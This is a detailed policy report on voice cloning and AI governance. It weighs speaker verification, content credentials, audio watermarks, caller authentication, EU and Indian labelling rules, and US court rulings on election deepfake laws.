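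Gerstner, who works at the US National Security Agency, found that even an ordinary verifier can help distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. In a test on 46 people with about two minutes of enrolment speech each, a randomly chosen real clip scored higher than a randomly chosen fake one 98% of the time (an AUC of 0.98). On the In-the-Wild recordings of public figures, the AUC was 0.91. These results are consistent with the high acceptance rates that Hong and colleagues found. Clones tend to score a little below genuine speech, but a threshold set to keep out other people is usually too low to catch them. The 0.98 may also be partly due to shared microphones and rooms, because the reference speech and the real test clips came from the same set of video calls.

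### Telling who is speaking through a clone

A minister might use software that resynthesises their voice to clean up a poor connection. A detector would rightly call the result synthetic, but the minister would still be the one talking. Audio Avatar Fingerprinting, which Gerstner proposes for such cases, assumes that the speech is synthetic and tries to identify the person whose speech drives the clone. This can work because voice conversion may preserve that person's rhythm and other habits of speech.

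To test this, Gerstner had each of the 46 people drive a clone of their own voice and clones of the other 45, producing 4 hours 45 minutes of self-driven speech and about 90 hours of speech driven by somebody else. The unmodified verifier matched clips by how the voice sounded, so when its reference was a person's self-driven clips, it also accepted clones of that person driven by others. Gerstner then retrained it on 40 people to group clips by driver and tested it on the other six. The results improved, but Gerstner presents them as curves for each person, without an overall error rate. Six people are also too few to show that the method would work for a government.

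The method also identifies the driver without showing whether they have permission to use the voice. If a press officer voices a message in a minister's cloned voice with the minister's consent, the fingerprint would still be the press officer's. Text-to-speech has no human driver to identify. The method is best suited to live conversion, where an impostor's habits of speech could reveal them even if the cloned voice is perfect.

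### What officials could gain from it

Public archives make enrolment easy, because a government could build a reference for a foreign minister from years of interviews and speeches, covering different moods and microphones, without asking for a sample. It should favour recent recordings, since voices change with age, and include telephone speech if it intends to check calls. A cold can change a voice overnight, and Gerstner also warns that speaking style varies with emotion and surroundings, so a frightened or exhausted official may fail the test when the message is most urgent.

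Mismatched recordings can mislead human examiners too. In *When Voices Lie*, Fernández and Flores Báez describe a disputed phone recording in a 2025 court case in Puerto Rico. They compared two utterances of a name in the recording with studio samples of the alleged speaker. The pitch was 336 to 384 hertz in the disputed clips and 227 to 253 hertz in the studio samples. They took this and other differences as evidence of synthesis or heavy editing. But people raise their pitch when they call out to somebody, and phone lines distort speech. A fairer reference would have been a recording of the speaker calling out the name over a telephone.

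A change in speaking style can cause verification errors on its own. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, cites an experiment with ten voice actors in which a verifier's equal error rate was 2.60% within one acting style and 25.10% across styles. Politicians vary their voices less than actors do, but a recording of a conference speech is still a poor reference for verifying a whispered phone call.

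Errors also increase when the software has to search a list of people without a claimed speaker to check. Kato compared clones with recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. At one threshold, a general verifier missed 32% of the clones that one system made of listed actors, and wrongly matched about half the clones of unlisted people to a listed actor. A verifier trained on Japanese voice actors reduced the false matches to between 1.5% and 10%. A newsroom that compared an anonymous leaked recording with a list of every minister could similarly accuse the wrong one.

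A poor voice match is a good reason to call the supposed sender of a message back, but a good match should not be enough to authorise anything. Hong and colleagues likewise recommend combining voice checks with other proof of identity. An office that calls back regardless of the match gains little from the software, except perhaps help deciding which messages to check first.

Storing voice data creates its own risks. A leaked set of enrolment recordings would give an impostor clean material for cloning, and the people recorded could not change their voices as they would a stolen password. Such a leak would add little risk for a president whose speeches are already online, but much more for an adviser or relative who rarely speaks in public. A government that can recognise its officials' voices could also use the same files to identify a whistleblower in a leaked recording.

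## Whether signatures, watermarks and verified calls can prove a voice is real

Detectors and speaker verification both judge the sound of a recording. Provenance is separate evidence of where the recording came from and how it was edited, so it could still help if nobody could hear the difference between clones and real speech. It only works if somebody attaches the evidence and every program that later handles the file preserves it.

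### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits. They follow an open standard named C2PA after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Suppose a minister's press office records a speech with software that supports Content Credentials. The software computes a hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the audio. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and, according to Vakulov's *Can Metadata Standards Like C2PA Fight Deepfakes?* (2025), the file's creator. It then signs the record with the office's secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a trusted organisation links that key to the office's name.

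If an editor later trims the speech in compatible software, the program adds a second signed record with a new hash, a description of the edit and a link to the first record. A listener's software recomputes the hash and checks each signature. The hash would no longer match if somebody changed "approved" to "rejected" in a signed speech. The best detector in the Brazilian test missed most edits of this kind. But a forger can also discard the record, and then only a listener who expected a signature would notice a problem.

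A valid credential proves that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that a real person spoke. If someone plays a cloned voice to a recorder that signs whatever its microphone picks up, the fake will have a valid signature. The value of a credential therefore depends on who signed it. A government ministry's signature is strong evidence that the ministry stands behind the recording, while a signature from an unknown phone adds little evidence beyond the owner's claim that the recording is real.

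A missing credential means very little at present. According to Sherwood News, most uploads to social platforms probably come from tools that add no credentials, and taking a screenshot of an image removes them. Re-recording a speech from a loudspeaker also removes them. A credential survives compression if the program supports the standard and logs the change. Other programs may drop the credential or keep one that no longer matches the file, so even a genuine recording can fail a check. A cloning system that doesn't use the standard adds no credential, so its output lacks one, as most genuine recordings do.

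### Alex Bores's case for signing by default

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was then running for Congress, called deepfakes "a solvable problem" in a podcast interview described by Smith (2025) in *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a ‘solvable problem’*. He compares the problem to online banking, which sceptics in the 1990s doubted consumers would ever trust. HTTPS changed that by using digital certificates to verify that a website is authentic. Bores says C2PA applies basically the same technique to images, video and audio, and he prefers it to training people to spot flaws in fakes. He wants most legitimate media to carry credentials, so that people would distrust a file without them as they would distrust a bank's website without HTTPS.

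How much listeners should distrust a recording without a credential depends on how many genuine recordings are signed. If a share *c* of genuine recordings has a valid credential and no fake does, a missing credential multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by 1 / (1 − *c*). The odds hardly change when *c* is 5%, but they rise twentyfold when *c* is 95%, about as much as after a warning from a detector that is right 95% of the time. Bores told the podcast that the credential needs to become "the default option" because creators have to attach it.

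The blog post *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes*, on flyingpenguin, replies that Bores offers half a solution, without the half that matters most for deepfakes. The comparison with HTTPS fails in two ways. Someone who visits a bank's website knows which address to expect, but someone who receives a leaked clip doesn't know who should have signed it. Browsers also check certificates automatically, whereas many platforms don't show users any credentials. Weatherbed, in *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*, reports that videos from OpenAI's Sora generator carried credentials meant to help platforms tag them, but viewers were not seeing the tags. *Reality is losing the deepfake war* adds that C2PA began mainly as a tool for photographers and that only some of the necessary companies have adopted it, and only half-heartedly.

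Bores's case is stronger for official statements than for leaks. If a ministry signed everything it published, a journalist could reasonably ask why a supposed announcement had no signature. But even if 95% of official speeches were signed, the share for secret recordings might be close to zero. The standard allows a device to sign without naming its owner, though the time and type of device could still help an employer find a whistleblower. Hyperdimensional's *Deepfakes and the Art of the Possible* supports C2PA, though not as a complete solution, and predicts that people will eventually assume anything unverified is AI-generated. That assumption would benefit a politician caught on a genuine but unsigned recording.

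### Watermarks in generated speech

A watermark is a signal hidden in generated audio that matching software can detect later. Because it is part of the sound, it remains when a platform strips the file's metadata. Some systems add a faint pattern to finished speech. Others add the watermark while the model generates the speech, for example by influencing which tokens it chooses. Tokens are the small coded units from which many models assemble speech.

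Watermark detection software performs a statistical test. Suppose it checks 40 places in a clip, and unmarked speech has a 50% chance of matching the hidden pattern at each one. Unmarked speech will match at about 20 places by chance, and at 30 or more in only about one in 900 clips, so 30 matches are good evidence of a watermark. If later processing damages the mark and leaves 24 matches, little evidence remains, because about 13% of unmarked clips would have at least that many.

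*Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) reports the strength of watermark evidence for two speech generators. Each score is the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability that unmarked speech would match the watermark at least as well by chance, so a score of 2 corresponds to a 1% false alarm rate.

| Average score | CosyVoice3 | Spark-TTS |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Baseline watermark | 1.56 | 9.24 |
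| The paper's watermark | 13.93 | 17.81 |

The baseline worked well on one generator but fell short of the 1% threshold on the other, so a watermark that works on one cloning system may not work on another. Unmarked speech would reach a score of 13.93 only about once in 85 trillion clips. The paper also tested its watermark against filtering, noise, cropping, speed changes, MP3 compression and four neural codecs.

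Neural codecs are the hardest of these for a watermark to survive. They compress speech into a compact code and then generate new sound from it. MP3 compression keeps an approximation of the original waveform, but a neural codec replaces the waveform, so a watermark that is not represented in the code disappears. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) calls this change "qualitatively different and more destructive", and *NeuMark* (2026) warns that a watermark can survive ordinary audio edits and still fail against a neural codec. This can happen without a deliberate attack, because neural codecs and noise-removal programs are a routine part of storing, sending and processing audio, according to *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026). The paper also reports that existing watermarks added after generation fail under them.

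Newer designs do better. *NeuMark* places the mark in the features of speech that codecs preserve. Chernin and Fetaya train their system on distorted audio and add an error-correcting code, which lets the software recover a message from a partly damaged mark. They report better robustness than earlier methods with similar sound quality. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) found that the codec used in training makes a large difference. Training with Mimi or SNAC, which compress speech heavily but keep it sounding good, gave promising resistance to codecs not used in training. However, these are mostly developers' tests of their own designs. Playing a clone through a loudspeaker into a telephone would be a different test, because it combines echo, noise and line distortion.

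A detected watermark is good evidence that a clip, or part of it, passed through a particular company's system. It does not show who used the system or whether they meant to deceive. Someone could also try to discredit a genuine recording by processing it with a tool that watermarks its output.

A missing watermark is weaker evidence. If software can still find a watermark in a share *w* of fakes, not finding one multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 1 − *w*. For a clip that was equally likely to be real or fake, the chance that it is fake falls to 23% if *w* is 70%, but only to 47% if *w* is 10%. A *w* of 10% may be more realistic for deliberate impersonation, because an impostor can choose a generator that adds no watermark.

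### Caller authentication

Phone companies in the United States and Canada use a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN to combat false caller ID. When a customer makes a call, the company signs a small digital record of the time, the number calling and the number called, and adds a rating. An A means the company knows the customer and knows they may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed their right to the number, and a C means it only passed on a call from elsewhere. The recipient's company checks the signature and may show a "verified" notice on the phone.

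An A rating is evidence about the phone number, not the voice, because the signature does not cover the sound. Compression, re-recording and the choice of voice generator therefore do not affect the rating. An impostor who rents a number legitimately can get an A and then imitate anyone. The calls impersonating Susie Wiles did not come from her number, so a correct rating could have helped only recipients who knew her number or asked whose number the call came from.

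A missing rating proves little, since older telephone equipment drops the signed record and many calls from abroad arrive without one. The reliability of a rating also depends on the company that issues it. The Federal Communications Commission found that Lingo Telecom had given the highest rating to the robocalls imitating President Biden, although they displayed somebody else's number. The system does not cover internet services such as Signal, WhatsApp and Zoom, which impostors used in the Rubio, Kuleba and Singapore cases.

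### Marking duties under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output and supply a way to detect them. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must label deepfakes in a way people can see or hear. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the marking duty to realistic speech in a specific person's voice, and their examples of deepfakes include a podcast with cloned presenters. Providers must also design AI agents that talk to people to disclose that they are artificial and whom they represent. This duty would cover an agent that phones a legislator's office.

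The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The grace period for older generators ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) noted that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Nobody has to mark material made before 2 August. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two limits applies.

Several exemptions matter for cloned voices.

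| Case | Provider's mark | User's label |
|---|---|---|
| A private person posts a deepfake on social media | Required | Not required |
| A professional publishes an obvious satire | Required | Required, but it need not spoil the work |
| Software only removes noise from real speech | Not required | Not required |
| A developer releases an open-source model, not a complete system | Not required | Depends on who uses the model |
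| The law authorises the use for investigating crime | Not required | Not required |

A private person who runs an open-source voice model at home may therefore escape both duties, though laws against fraud would still apply. The Commission also exempts customised synthetic voices that let people with disabilities communicate, so some synthetic speech would be unmarked even if everyone obeyed the law. Unrecorded live content may also be exempt, but only if marking is not technically feasible and the audience knows the content is artificial, so an impostor's live call would not qualify.

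Providers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the law. No single technique meets all of the law's requirements, according to Tech Policy Press, so the code combines several. It calls for signed metadata and a hidden watermark, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news media. The IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that fits the code's description of the metadata. Signatories must also forbid their users to remove the metadata. Checking a clip for watermarks currently means trying each company's tool in turn, but signatories must make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027.

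By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the providers' part of the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency, according to the European Commission. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the voice company Resemble AI. ElevenLabs, whose software produced the Biden robocall, was not on the list, although companies can also comply by other means. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names ElevenLabs and OpenAI among Google's partners in promoting its SynthID watermark. Massin also worries that many overlapping labels could confuse people, a concern similar to Masnick's objection that a mark does not separate honest uses from dishonest ones.

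The marks still have to reach the listener, and Article 50 does not require platforms that only distribute other people's content to preserve them. These platforms are not deployers, though the guidelines encourage them to keep the marks. The largest platforms have separate duties under another EU law to reduce risks to elections, which can include labelling deepfakes. Article 50 should make careless or casual fakes easier to trace, but it will do less against impostors who deliberately choose a cloning system that adds no mark.

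### India's labelling rules

India places more of the burden on platforms. Its government announced amended rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. They cover synthetic audio and video that depicts people or events in a way that seems real. Lawful synthetic content needs a prominent label, and audio needs a disclosure at the beginning, according to IndiaLaw's *IT Rules 2026 Corporate Playbook*. The rules also require platforms to prevent content that misrepresents someone's voice in a way likely to deceive.

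Mondaq lists permanent metadata and a unique identifier among the requirements. Vision IAS (2026), an exam-coaching service, adds that platforms must not let users remove these marks, and that large social media companies must require users to declare synthetic content and must verify those declarations. Platforms that do not comply may lose their protection from liability for what users post.

The duty to verify declarations goes further than Article 50 by addressing dishonest users who declare a fake to be real. But if the clone is unmarked, the platform has to rely on a detector to check the declaration. The spoken disclosure is easier to get around, because an excerpt that starts a few seconds later leaves it out. The European guidelines partly address this by asking for further disclosures where people are likely to miss the beginning.

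Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of being notified, down from 36, and deal with impersonation complaints within two hours. *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes* (IANS, 2026) reports that a minister confirmed these deadlines in parliament on 6 August. Singh (2026) warns in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that short deadlines may push platforms to automate removal and remove lawful parody and political commentary. The deadlines could get a fake removed before an election, but they leave hardly any time to establish that a disputed recording is genuine.

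### Calling back, code words and official channels

A 67-year-old man in Kolkata got a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance named Ajoy and said that a relative in hospital urgently needed money. He transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour and only then contacted the real Ajoy, who had never called. Seth (2026), who describes the case in *When your voice is no longer proof*, advises people to end such a call and ring back on a number already saved in their phone, never one the caller supplies. The Kolkata victim and the businessman in Singapore both made this check too late.

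Calling back confirms a request with the person who supposedly made it, so it works however good the clone is. If nobody answers, the request is still unconfirmed and the recipient should wait. The method fails if the impostor controls the saved number or the phone itself. Wiles believed that someone had hacked her phone, so anyone checking an important request from her would have done better to call the White House switchboard.

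Like the FBI, Seth suggests that families agree on a private code word. Officials could do the same, with their staff arranging the words in person. A correct answer proves only that the caller knows the word, so the two sides should replace it after use in case somebody was listening. The recipient should ask for the word and never give it, since an impostor could pretend to run the check to learn it. Code words suit two people who speak regularly but are less practical for a minister with hundreds of contacts, because each shared word is another secret that can leak.

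A government can publish every speech in full on its own website, so that anyone who hears a surprising clip can look for the original and check whether the clip was misleadingly edited. This already provides much of what Bores wants for official statements, because the browser confirms the site's address and the public can find out which address belongs to the ministry. A hacker would have to break into the site to post a fake there. If a supposed announcement is missing from the site, that is good evidence it is fake, but it is almost no evidence against a private remark, which the government wouldn't have published anyway.

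### A genuine statement and a fake

Suppose a technology minister records a statement that the government will keep its AI licensing bill. The press office signs the file, publishes it and leaves a copy as a voicemail for the chair of a legislative committee. An impostor clones the minister's voice with an open-source system that adds no watermark, and makes a clip saying that the government will drop the bill. The impostor posts the clip online and leaves it as a voicemail for the same chair, calling from a legitimately rented number. The table covers the case where the phone companies rate both calls correctly.

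| Check | Genuine statement | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials on the original file | Valid signature from the ministry | None |
| Content Credentials on a re-recorded copy | None | None |
| Watermark | None | None |
| Caller authentication | A rating for the ministry's number | A rating for the impostor's number |
| Call to the ministry's known number | The ministry confirms it | The ministry denies it |
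| Ministry's website | Full recording | No such statement |

Once people start sharing re-recorded copies, neither credentials nor watermarks can distinguish the two statements, although software might have identified the fake if the impostor had used a service whose watermark survives re-recording. The chair could still tell the statements apart with one phone call, and a reporter could do so by visiting the website.

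Suppose the minister really had told colleagues in private that the government would drop the bill, and one of them secretly recorded it. The recording has no credential or watermark, the website contains no such statement, and the ministry denies it when the chair calls. Every check gives the same result as for the fake. To find out the truth, the committee would need the original file, the person who recorded it, or someone else who was in the room.

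## What the law forbids and where free speech limits it

Punishing an impostor requires a law that covers the impostor's conduct and someone able to enforce it. In the United States, the laws against private deception are old and face few free speech objections. Public fakes of candidates are much harder to regulate because courts treat many of them as political speech, which the First Amendment can protect even when it is false.

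### Robocalls and the FCC's ruling of February 2024

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Calls that use them are still legal but subject to the same restrictions as other recorded calls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), correcting the FCC's (2024) announcement that the ruling made such voices illegal in robocalls. The main restriction is consent. According to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024), a caller generally needs the recipient's prior express consent to play an artificial voice to a home line, and the act also restricts calls to mobile numbers and emergency lines.

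Inside Global Tech (2024) reports that the restrictions still apply when a live agent controls the artificial voice and appears to be the one speaking. They might therefore cover an impostor who uses voice conversion during an ordinary phone call.

The ruling probably does not cover the voicemails that a Marco Rubio impersonator left on Signal, because the act regulates calls to telephone lines and numbers, while a Signal voice message is a file sent over the internet. The act's damages would also be trivial for an intelligence service that makes a single call, though they could ruin a company that makes thousands. A recipient can usually recover $500 for an unlawful call, or up to $1,500 for a deliberate one.

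### Fraud and impersonation

Older criminal laws are better suited to impostors who contact people privately, because they apply whatever technology the impostor uses. The federal wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically, and carries a penalty of up to 20 years in prison. Another federal law forbids pretending to be a US official and then either acting as one or using the pretence to demand money, documents or anything else of value. The impostor who posed as Susie Wiles and asked a lawmaker for a list of possible pardons may well have broken that law, even if the voice was not synthetic.

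These laws leave gaps. An impostor who tricks someone into an indiscreet remark about a negotiation may have obtained no money or property, which makes a wire fraud charge difficult. The law on impersonating US officials would not have covered the impostor who posed as Dmytro Kuleba, a Ukrainian. The greatest difficulty is finding the impostor. The State Department did not know who was behind the Rubio messages, and prosecutors can rarely reach a suspect in a hostile country.

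### State laws on election deepfakes

Federal law does not specifically regulate deepfakes in political advertisements, but by June 2026 more than 30 states had passed laws that do, according to Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most of these states require a label. Some, including Maryland and Texas, ban realistic imitations meant to deceive voters, and others let people sue over the use of their voice or likeness. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

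Federal judges have ruled against three of these laws. A law that restricts speech because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. The judges in California and Montana accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but all three states failed the second part of the test.

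| Law | What it restricts | Main objections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in a result | Favours some views and speakers; too broad; vague | Permanent injunction for the plaintiffs only, August 2025 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Reckless distribution of unlabelled deceptive advertisements in election years | Punishes a mere risk of harm; vague | Permanent injunction, January 2026 |
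| Montana SB 25 | Unlabelled deepfakes of candidates or parties in campaign messages within 60 days of voting | Restricts speech by content and viewpoint; too broad | Preliminary injunction for the plaintiffs only, September 2026 |

The California case began when Christopher Kohls made a video in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a summary by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Governor Gavin Newsom condemned the video and later signed AB 2839. Judge John Mendez blocked the law within weeks, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", the Associated Press (2024) reported.

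Mendez gave his full reasons in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The law punished only fakes that hurt a candidate, not those that helped one. Anyone who received a fake could sue, even over a repost. The law allowed satire only with a label that would often have filled the screen, which Mendez said would "kill the joke". The state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video was illegal.

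Mendez also accepted that some deepfakes had deceived voters, citing the Biden robocall. He suggested that California could instead target false statements about when, where or how to vote, or false speech that actually interferes with voters. A narrower law like this, if carefully written, could cover the robocall, which misled people about the effect of voting in the primary.

The injunction protects only the plaintiffs, so California could in principle enforce AB 2839 against other people, who could cite the ruling in their defence. A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label political deepfakes. According to Holtzman Vogel's *Don't California My Arizona*, Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. That decision covers only X and Rumble, as Legal Newsline notes, and California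 has appealed.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) describes the Hawaii case in detail. Judge Shanlyn Park objected that the law required no actual harm, only "reckless disregard of the risk". Speakers would have had to guess how voters might react, and officials could have applied their own political judgment. The state conceded that much of what the law restricted was already defamation. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire.

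Wiley attributes the California and Hawaii defeats to missing exemptions for satire, but the Montana case suggests an exemption is not enough. Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) exempts satire and parody without requiring a label. A political committee still faced complaints over flyers that added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates. The state's election regulator eventually concluded that the flyers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026).

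Judge Susan Watters blocked enforcement against the committee anyway. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that she considered the law to restrict speech based on viewpoint. The law covered deepfakes meant to injure a candidate's reputation or otherwise deceive voters, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Her ruling does not settle how a court would treat a cloned voice, because it is preliminary and the flyers contained no sound.

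Minnesota can still enforce its 2023 ban. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend it because the state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). That decision is little guide to whether the ban is constitutional. The rulings in the other three states come from trial judges, whose decisions do not bind other courts.

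### Whether a correction can arrive in time

The case for these laws is strongest just before a vote. Unlike a false leaflet, a cloned voice seems to prove the claim being made, so a candidate who denies a recording has to persuade voters to distrust what they think they heard. Winning a defamation suit two years later will not change the election result. Supporters can also say that a labelling rule leaves people free to publish whatever they like.

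Hawaii's expert argued that deepfakes are so realistic and spread so fast that corrections come too late. The plaintiffs' expert replied that the same is true of written falsehoods, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces their spread. Park found that correction and voter education were workable alternatives to the law.

Park relies on education, which looks doubtful as a defense against cloned voices. Training barely helped the listeners Mai and colleagues tested, and warnings about fakes can also help politicians disown real recordings. Correction has worked better, at least when the facts are simple. The White House exposed the Biden robocall before the polls opened, but clearing the Pikesville principal took three months.

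The same delay supports the free speech side. A law against fakes requires somebody to decide what is fake, and the politician in the recording has an interest in the answer. A candidate caught on a genuine tape could call it a deepfake and threaten to sue anyone who shared it. A newspaper would probably win in the end, but it might hold the story until after the vote. A deepfake law could therefore increase the liar's dividend. The Montana regulator took nearly four months to conclude that the flyers were satire, and the primary was over by then.

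The law firm Holtzman Vogel prefers Arizona's approach, which lets a person ask a court to declare that a recording is a digital impersonation. In most cases the declaration is the only remedy. This gives voters an authoritative correction without silencing anybody. But a judge would have only days to decide a question like the one that divided the experts in Pikesville.

### Spoken labels and real quotations

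Labels burden audio more than video, because a viewer can read a caption while watching a joke, but a spoken label has to interrupt it. Hawaii required a spoken disclaimer at both the beginning and the end. Montana requires one lasting at least eight seconds, which is 27% of a 30-second radio advertisement. In the California ruling, Mendez cited an appeals court decision that a warning covering 20% of a drinks advertisement was too burdensome.

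Clones that read real quotations are harder to classify. Hawaii's law covered speech in which a person "did not in fact engage". The Republicans' synthetic video of Chuck Schumer used his real words in a fabricated performance, so lawyers could argue either way about whether that wording covered such a video. A defamation claim would be weak if the quotation was accurate and in context.

The best argument for allowing such clips is that voters are entitled to hear what their leaders have said, and newsreaders have always read quotations aloud. The best objection is that the clone adds a tone the speaker may never have used, and even if a label warns listeners, they still hear that tone.

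### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act (S. 4591) would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. It would make consent the main question, so a use could be unlawful even if the words were true. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a cosponsor, says it would protect students and ordinary Americans as well as artists (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

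The NO FAKES Act would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that they would also have to monitor for such content. The version introduced in 2025 exempted news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, satire and parody. A campaign could argue that the Schumer video was criticism, but a platform facing a large penalty might remove it before anyone tested that argument.

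On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked Blackburn's attempt to pass a bill that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Judging from that description, the bill was very probably the NO FAKES Act. If the Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

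Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, as an amendment to copyright law. It would bar anyone from publicly sharing a realistic digital imitation of a person's body, face or voice without consent, except in satire and parody. The protection would last for 50 years after the person's death. Unlike the American election laws, it would apply all year and protect people who are not candidates. European human rights law also gives Denmark more freedom to restrict such imitations than American lawmakers have, because European courts weigh free expression against the right to private life.

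### Three cases under American law

The table applies these rules to three invented cases. In the first, an impostor uses a cabinet secretary's voice on Signal to ask a legislator for an unpublished bill. In the second, an anonymous account posts a forged recording of a candidate two days before a vote. In the third, a comedian publishes a clip of a candidate's cloned voice, clearly labelled as satire.

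| Rule | Private message | Forged leak | Labelled satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Law on impersonating US officials | Probably broken | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply |
| State election laws | Not covered | Depends on the state | Usually exempt |
| Defamation | Unlikely to apply | Strong claim against the forger | Weak claim |
| NO FAKES Act, 2025 version | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably exempt |

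The NO FAKES Act would probably not cover private messages because the 2025 version, like the Danish proposal, applied to replicas made available to the public.

Some election laws may not cover a forged leak, the kind of fake that most worries supporters of these laws. Hawaii's law covered only advertisements that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot measure, so it might not have covered a supposed leak posted without comment. Montana's applies to people and groups "working in an official election capacity" who pay for or sponsor the fake, which may exclude an anonymous individual. California's was broad enough to cover a forged leak, but its breadth was one reason the court rejected it. A candidate who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew the recording was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. That is easy to prove against the forger but difficult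 against someone who shared the clip believing it was real.

The satirist has the best free speech defence of the three, although people can still dispute whether a joke is obvious enough. Nithya Raman's complaint about the telephone line that imitated her depended partly on that question. If somebody removes the label from the satirist's clip and reposts it as genuine, a narrow law could hold that person responsible and not the satirist.

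## How exposed AI governance is to cloned voices

Nobody has documented a case in which a cloned voice deceived anyone into making a decision about AI policy. Politicians have played labelled clones to colleagues to argue for regulation, and a technology executive has shared a fake of a rival as a joke. Impostors have also targeted a proposed sanctions law and an American internet rule, but in writing. These cases show which parts of AI governance an impostor could reach, though not how often one would succeed. The lack of known attacks is more reassuring about public votes than about private talks, where a successful attack could stay hidden.

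### Clones played openly to legislators

On 16 May 2023, a US Senate subcommittee opened a hearing on AI oversight with a recording of its chairman's cloned voice warning about "what happens when technology outpaces regulation". The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, sat silently while it played and then said that neither the voice nor the words were his, The Washington Times (2023) reported. According to Connecticut Public (2023), cloning software had used his Senate floor speeches to imitate his voice, and ChatGPT had written the text. Blumenthal asked what would have happened if the clone had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership.

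The deception lasted a few minutes and nobody voted on anything, but Blumenthal thought it had an effect. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the record of a hearing held that July, he recalls that the clip "mesmerized and deeply frightened a lot of people". He said the impersonation supported fears he had since heard in Connecticut and elsewhere, and he argued for a new regulatory agency and for licensing companies that develop high-risk AI. He is not a neutral judge of his own demonstration, and he also said it was the image of an AI system out of control that held people's attention. But he may be right that a clone can affect AI policy by frightening people who know it is fake.

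The closest case to a cloned voice influencing a decision on AI happened in Georgia in March 2024. State representative Brad Thomas wanted a Senate committee to approve his bill, which would have made it a crime for campaigns and parties to deceive voters with AI-generated media within 90 days of an election. He played the committee cloned voices of two of the bill's opponents, state senator Colton Moore and the activist Mallory Staples, speaking in favour of it. Moore was not in the room when his cloned voice asked how anyone else could have a First Amendment right to use his voice to support a policy he rejected. A screen showed his photograph and a notice that AI had produced the voice.

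The Current GA's *Bill criminalizing AI use in deceptive election ads advanced by Georgia Senate* (2024) credits the bill's approval partly to a cloned voice. Nover's *Deepfake recordings make a point in Georgia* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 and that Thomas said the version he used cost about $50.

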